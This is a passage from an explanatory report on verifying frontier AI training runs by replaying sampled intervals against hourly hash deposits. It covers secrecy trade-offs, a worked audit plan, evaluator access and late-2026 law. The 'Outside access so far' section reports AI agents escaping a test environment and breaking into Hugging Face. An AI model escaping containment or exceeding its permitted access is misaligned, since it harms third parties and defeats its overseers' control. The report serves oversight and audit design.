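Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, but call it "a tall order". Moving the files would be easy, because a full state of Llama 3.1 405B would cross a 10-gigabit link in about an hour. Protecting a building that held several companies' weights, and stocking it with every trainer's type of chip, would be much harder. Such a data centre makes most sense between governments that would never accept a replay on each other's machines. For a national regulator, a locked room in the trainer's own data centre seems better. The auditor would inspect a small group of chips there and both sides would seal them, so the secrets would stay in the building and the trainer couldn't alter the machines.

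Hash deposits can't show that a record is true, so the auditor needs one of the other arrangements to check the entries they challenge.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a recent precedent for relying mainly on what companies disclose. Companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what METR could disclose, and then published a joint report. A similar review of a training run might turn up an invoice for more chips than the trainer declared, but it couldn't show that any particular training step took place.

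### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections would help because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI monitoring faces a similar conflict between verification and secrecy. Each additional check may reveal something valuable, but hiding that information leaves doubt about compliance. Better analysis software helps a monitor find both violations and secrets.

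Even routine data can reveal sensitive information. According to the article, a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. If a trainer deposited a hash every 1,000 steps, the time between deposits would also reveal the speed of the run. Depositing one every hour avoids this.

The article proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the monitor collected and kept. A sealed room that reports only whether hashes match comes close to this, and a zero-knowledge proof would come closer. But the article concedes that nobody knows whether such a separation would hold against a hostile state.

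The objection is much weaker for a company and its own regulator, which aren't rivals. Charnock and colleagues add that inspectors on site can be safer than remote ones, because the company doesn't have to send passwords or give access to the model over the internet. They also suggest barring inspectors from joining a competitor for a time, as American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for banks they supervised. An inspector bound by such a rule may pose less risk than an employee who can leave for a rival at any time.

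The sealed room protects the trainer's secrets only while the hashes match. If a hash doesn't match, the auditor has to look at hardware logs, tensors and perhaps code to find out why. The trainer therefore reveals the most information when something has gone wrong, so the two sides should agree in advance how far such an investigation can go.

### One audit, from claim to report

Suppose a company plans a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, with 1.15 million steps over 67 days on 16,384 chips. The following plan illustrates how that run could be audited. Nobody has carried out such an audit at this scale.

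**Scope.** The two sides first agree on a claim that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes the same starting point for evaluations of whether AI models covertly work against their developers. For a training run, the claim might be that the released weights were produced from the committed specification and dataset with at most 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The agreement specifies the sites, the dates, who may see what, who pays and who controls the report. It also states that the audit won't look for undeclared computation elsewhere.

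**Reference hashes.** Before the run, the company deposits hashes of the specification, dataset and starting weights. It then runs 100 practice steps, which the auditor repeats on the sealed machines. If the results differ by even one bit, they have to find out why before training starts, because any later mismatch would otherwise be ambiguous. During the run, the company deposits the latest hash of its log every hour.

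**Sampling plan.** The company saves the training run's full state every 100 steps, or about 173 times a day. After each day's last deposit, a random draw picks one of that day's intervals. The company keeps all the day's states until the auditor has finished with them, so it needs room for about two days' worth, or 1.7 petabytes. The auditor draws 67 intervals over the whole run. If a tenth of all intervals were false, the auditor would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing none of them. If only one were false, the auditor would miss it more than 99% of the time.

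**Replay.** Repeating an interval takes about 2,300 chip-hours. A sealed group of 128 chips, less than 1% of the cluster, could do this in 18 hours, which is fast enough to keep up with the run. Its software would have to add numbers in the same order as the full cluster. At $2 per chip-hour, all 67 replays would cost about $300,000. The auditor checks the starting state and the batches against their hashes, then compares the result of each step with the log. At the end, they check that the released weights match the final state.

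Even an honest run will produce some mismatches. At the error rates given earlier, chip faults would affect roughly 1 to 14 of the 67 intervals. When a replay doesn't match the record, the auditor first repeats the step on different chips. If the two replays match each other but not the record, the record contains an error, and the auditor looks for its cause in the maintenance logs and the other evidence described earlier.

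A temporary fault also prevents the auditor from checking the rest of the interval, because nobody can regenerate the faulty state from which the run continued. This would affect between a fifth and nine-tenths of 1,000-step intervals, which is a good reason to keep intervals short. The auditor can still compare the next saved state with the one the replay reached. The two will often be close after a small fault, but should not be after a long stretch of unrecorded training. The auditor then draws an extra interval from the same day, but keeps the original mismatch in the results.

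The agreement should also limit the number of mismatches. If tests of the chips predict faults in 5 of the intervals drawn, there is a less than 1% chance that faults alone would affect more than 11. But if a trainer falsified a tenth of all the intervals, only about 7 of those would be drawn, too few to exceed a limit of 11 on their own. Each mismatch therefore also needs its own evidence of a fault.

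**Finding.** The report should give one of three results:

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Pass | The intervals match, apart from a permitted number of mismatches with good evidence of chip faults. The released weights match the final state, and the compute is within the declared maximum. |
| Failure | The evidence rules out a chip fault, there are too many mismatches, the weights don't match, the compute exceeds the maximum, or the trainer can't produce the data for a drawn interval. |
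| No conclusion | The sealed machines can't repeat the practice steps, faults leave too much unchecked, a mismatch has no clear cause, or the auditor lacks access that the agreement didn't promise. |

A failure because of missing data doesn't prove that the trainer cheated, so the report should give the reason for each failure. A pass also needs careful wording, for example:

The auditor replayed one random interval of 100 steps from each of the 67 days. Of these, 63 matched the record in full. The other four contained errors, and based on the hardware logs, chip faults probably caused them. If a tenth of the run's intervals had been false, the chance of drawing none of them was less than 1 in 1,000. The auditor could easily have missed a few false intervals, and did not look for computation outside the declared run.

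### Outside access so far

The closest precedent is an investigation at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR sent two employees and a contractor and said it took no payment, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, published in October.

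Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the datasets it gave them, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation shows that a company will open internal logs to outsiders after a serious incident. If OpenAI had deposited hashes of its logs as it wrote them, the investigators could also have checked whether anyone had since changed or removed entries.

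In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began this work in November. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes model checkpoints, source code and training data. To replay a training run, an auditor would need much the same materials, plus the optimiser's values and the hashes deposited during the run. But the assessors' published tasks concern how models behave and whether safeguards work. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its stated tasks don't include checking the record of that run's computation.

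The access is also narrower than an employee's. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on its approved list.

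Interviews work only if employees feel free to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

Companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how they affect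 its conclusions. A replay audit should cause fewer of these disputes, because its main finding needs only a few numbers and reveals little about the model.

### What laws and agreements required in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering records of computation. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training. The Commission can demand this documentation, request further information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access to the source code. But the Act doesn't require a company to save training states or deposit hashes during a run, so the Commission could replay a run only if the company had chosen to keep a suitable record.

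Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to independently audit their compliance with the relevant section of the law. Among other things, that section requires a published framework describing how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The clauses that Charnock and colleagues quote don't mention training records, so an auditor might see those records only if the developer had included them in its framework.

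California already requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. In 2026, it added a framework for independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors. The registry helps companies find auditors but doesn't create the records those auditors would need. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither duty requires a record that someone could replay.

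The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments: internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Reuters reports that the companies later agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. None of the quoted commitments mentions records of computation, but a company could still write hourly hash deposits into its contract with the auditor without waiting for a new law.
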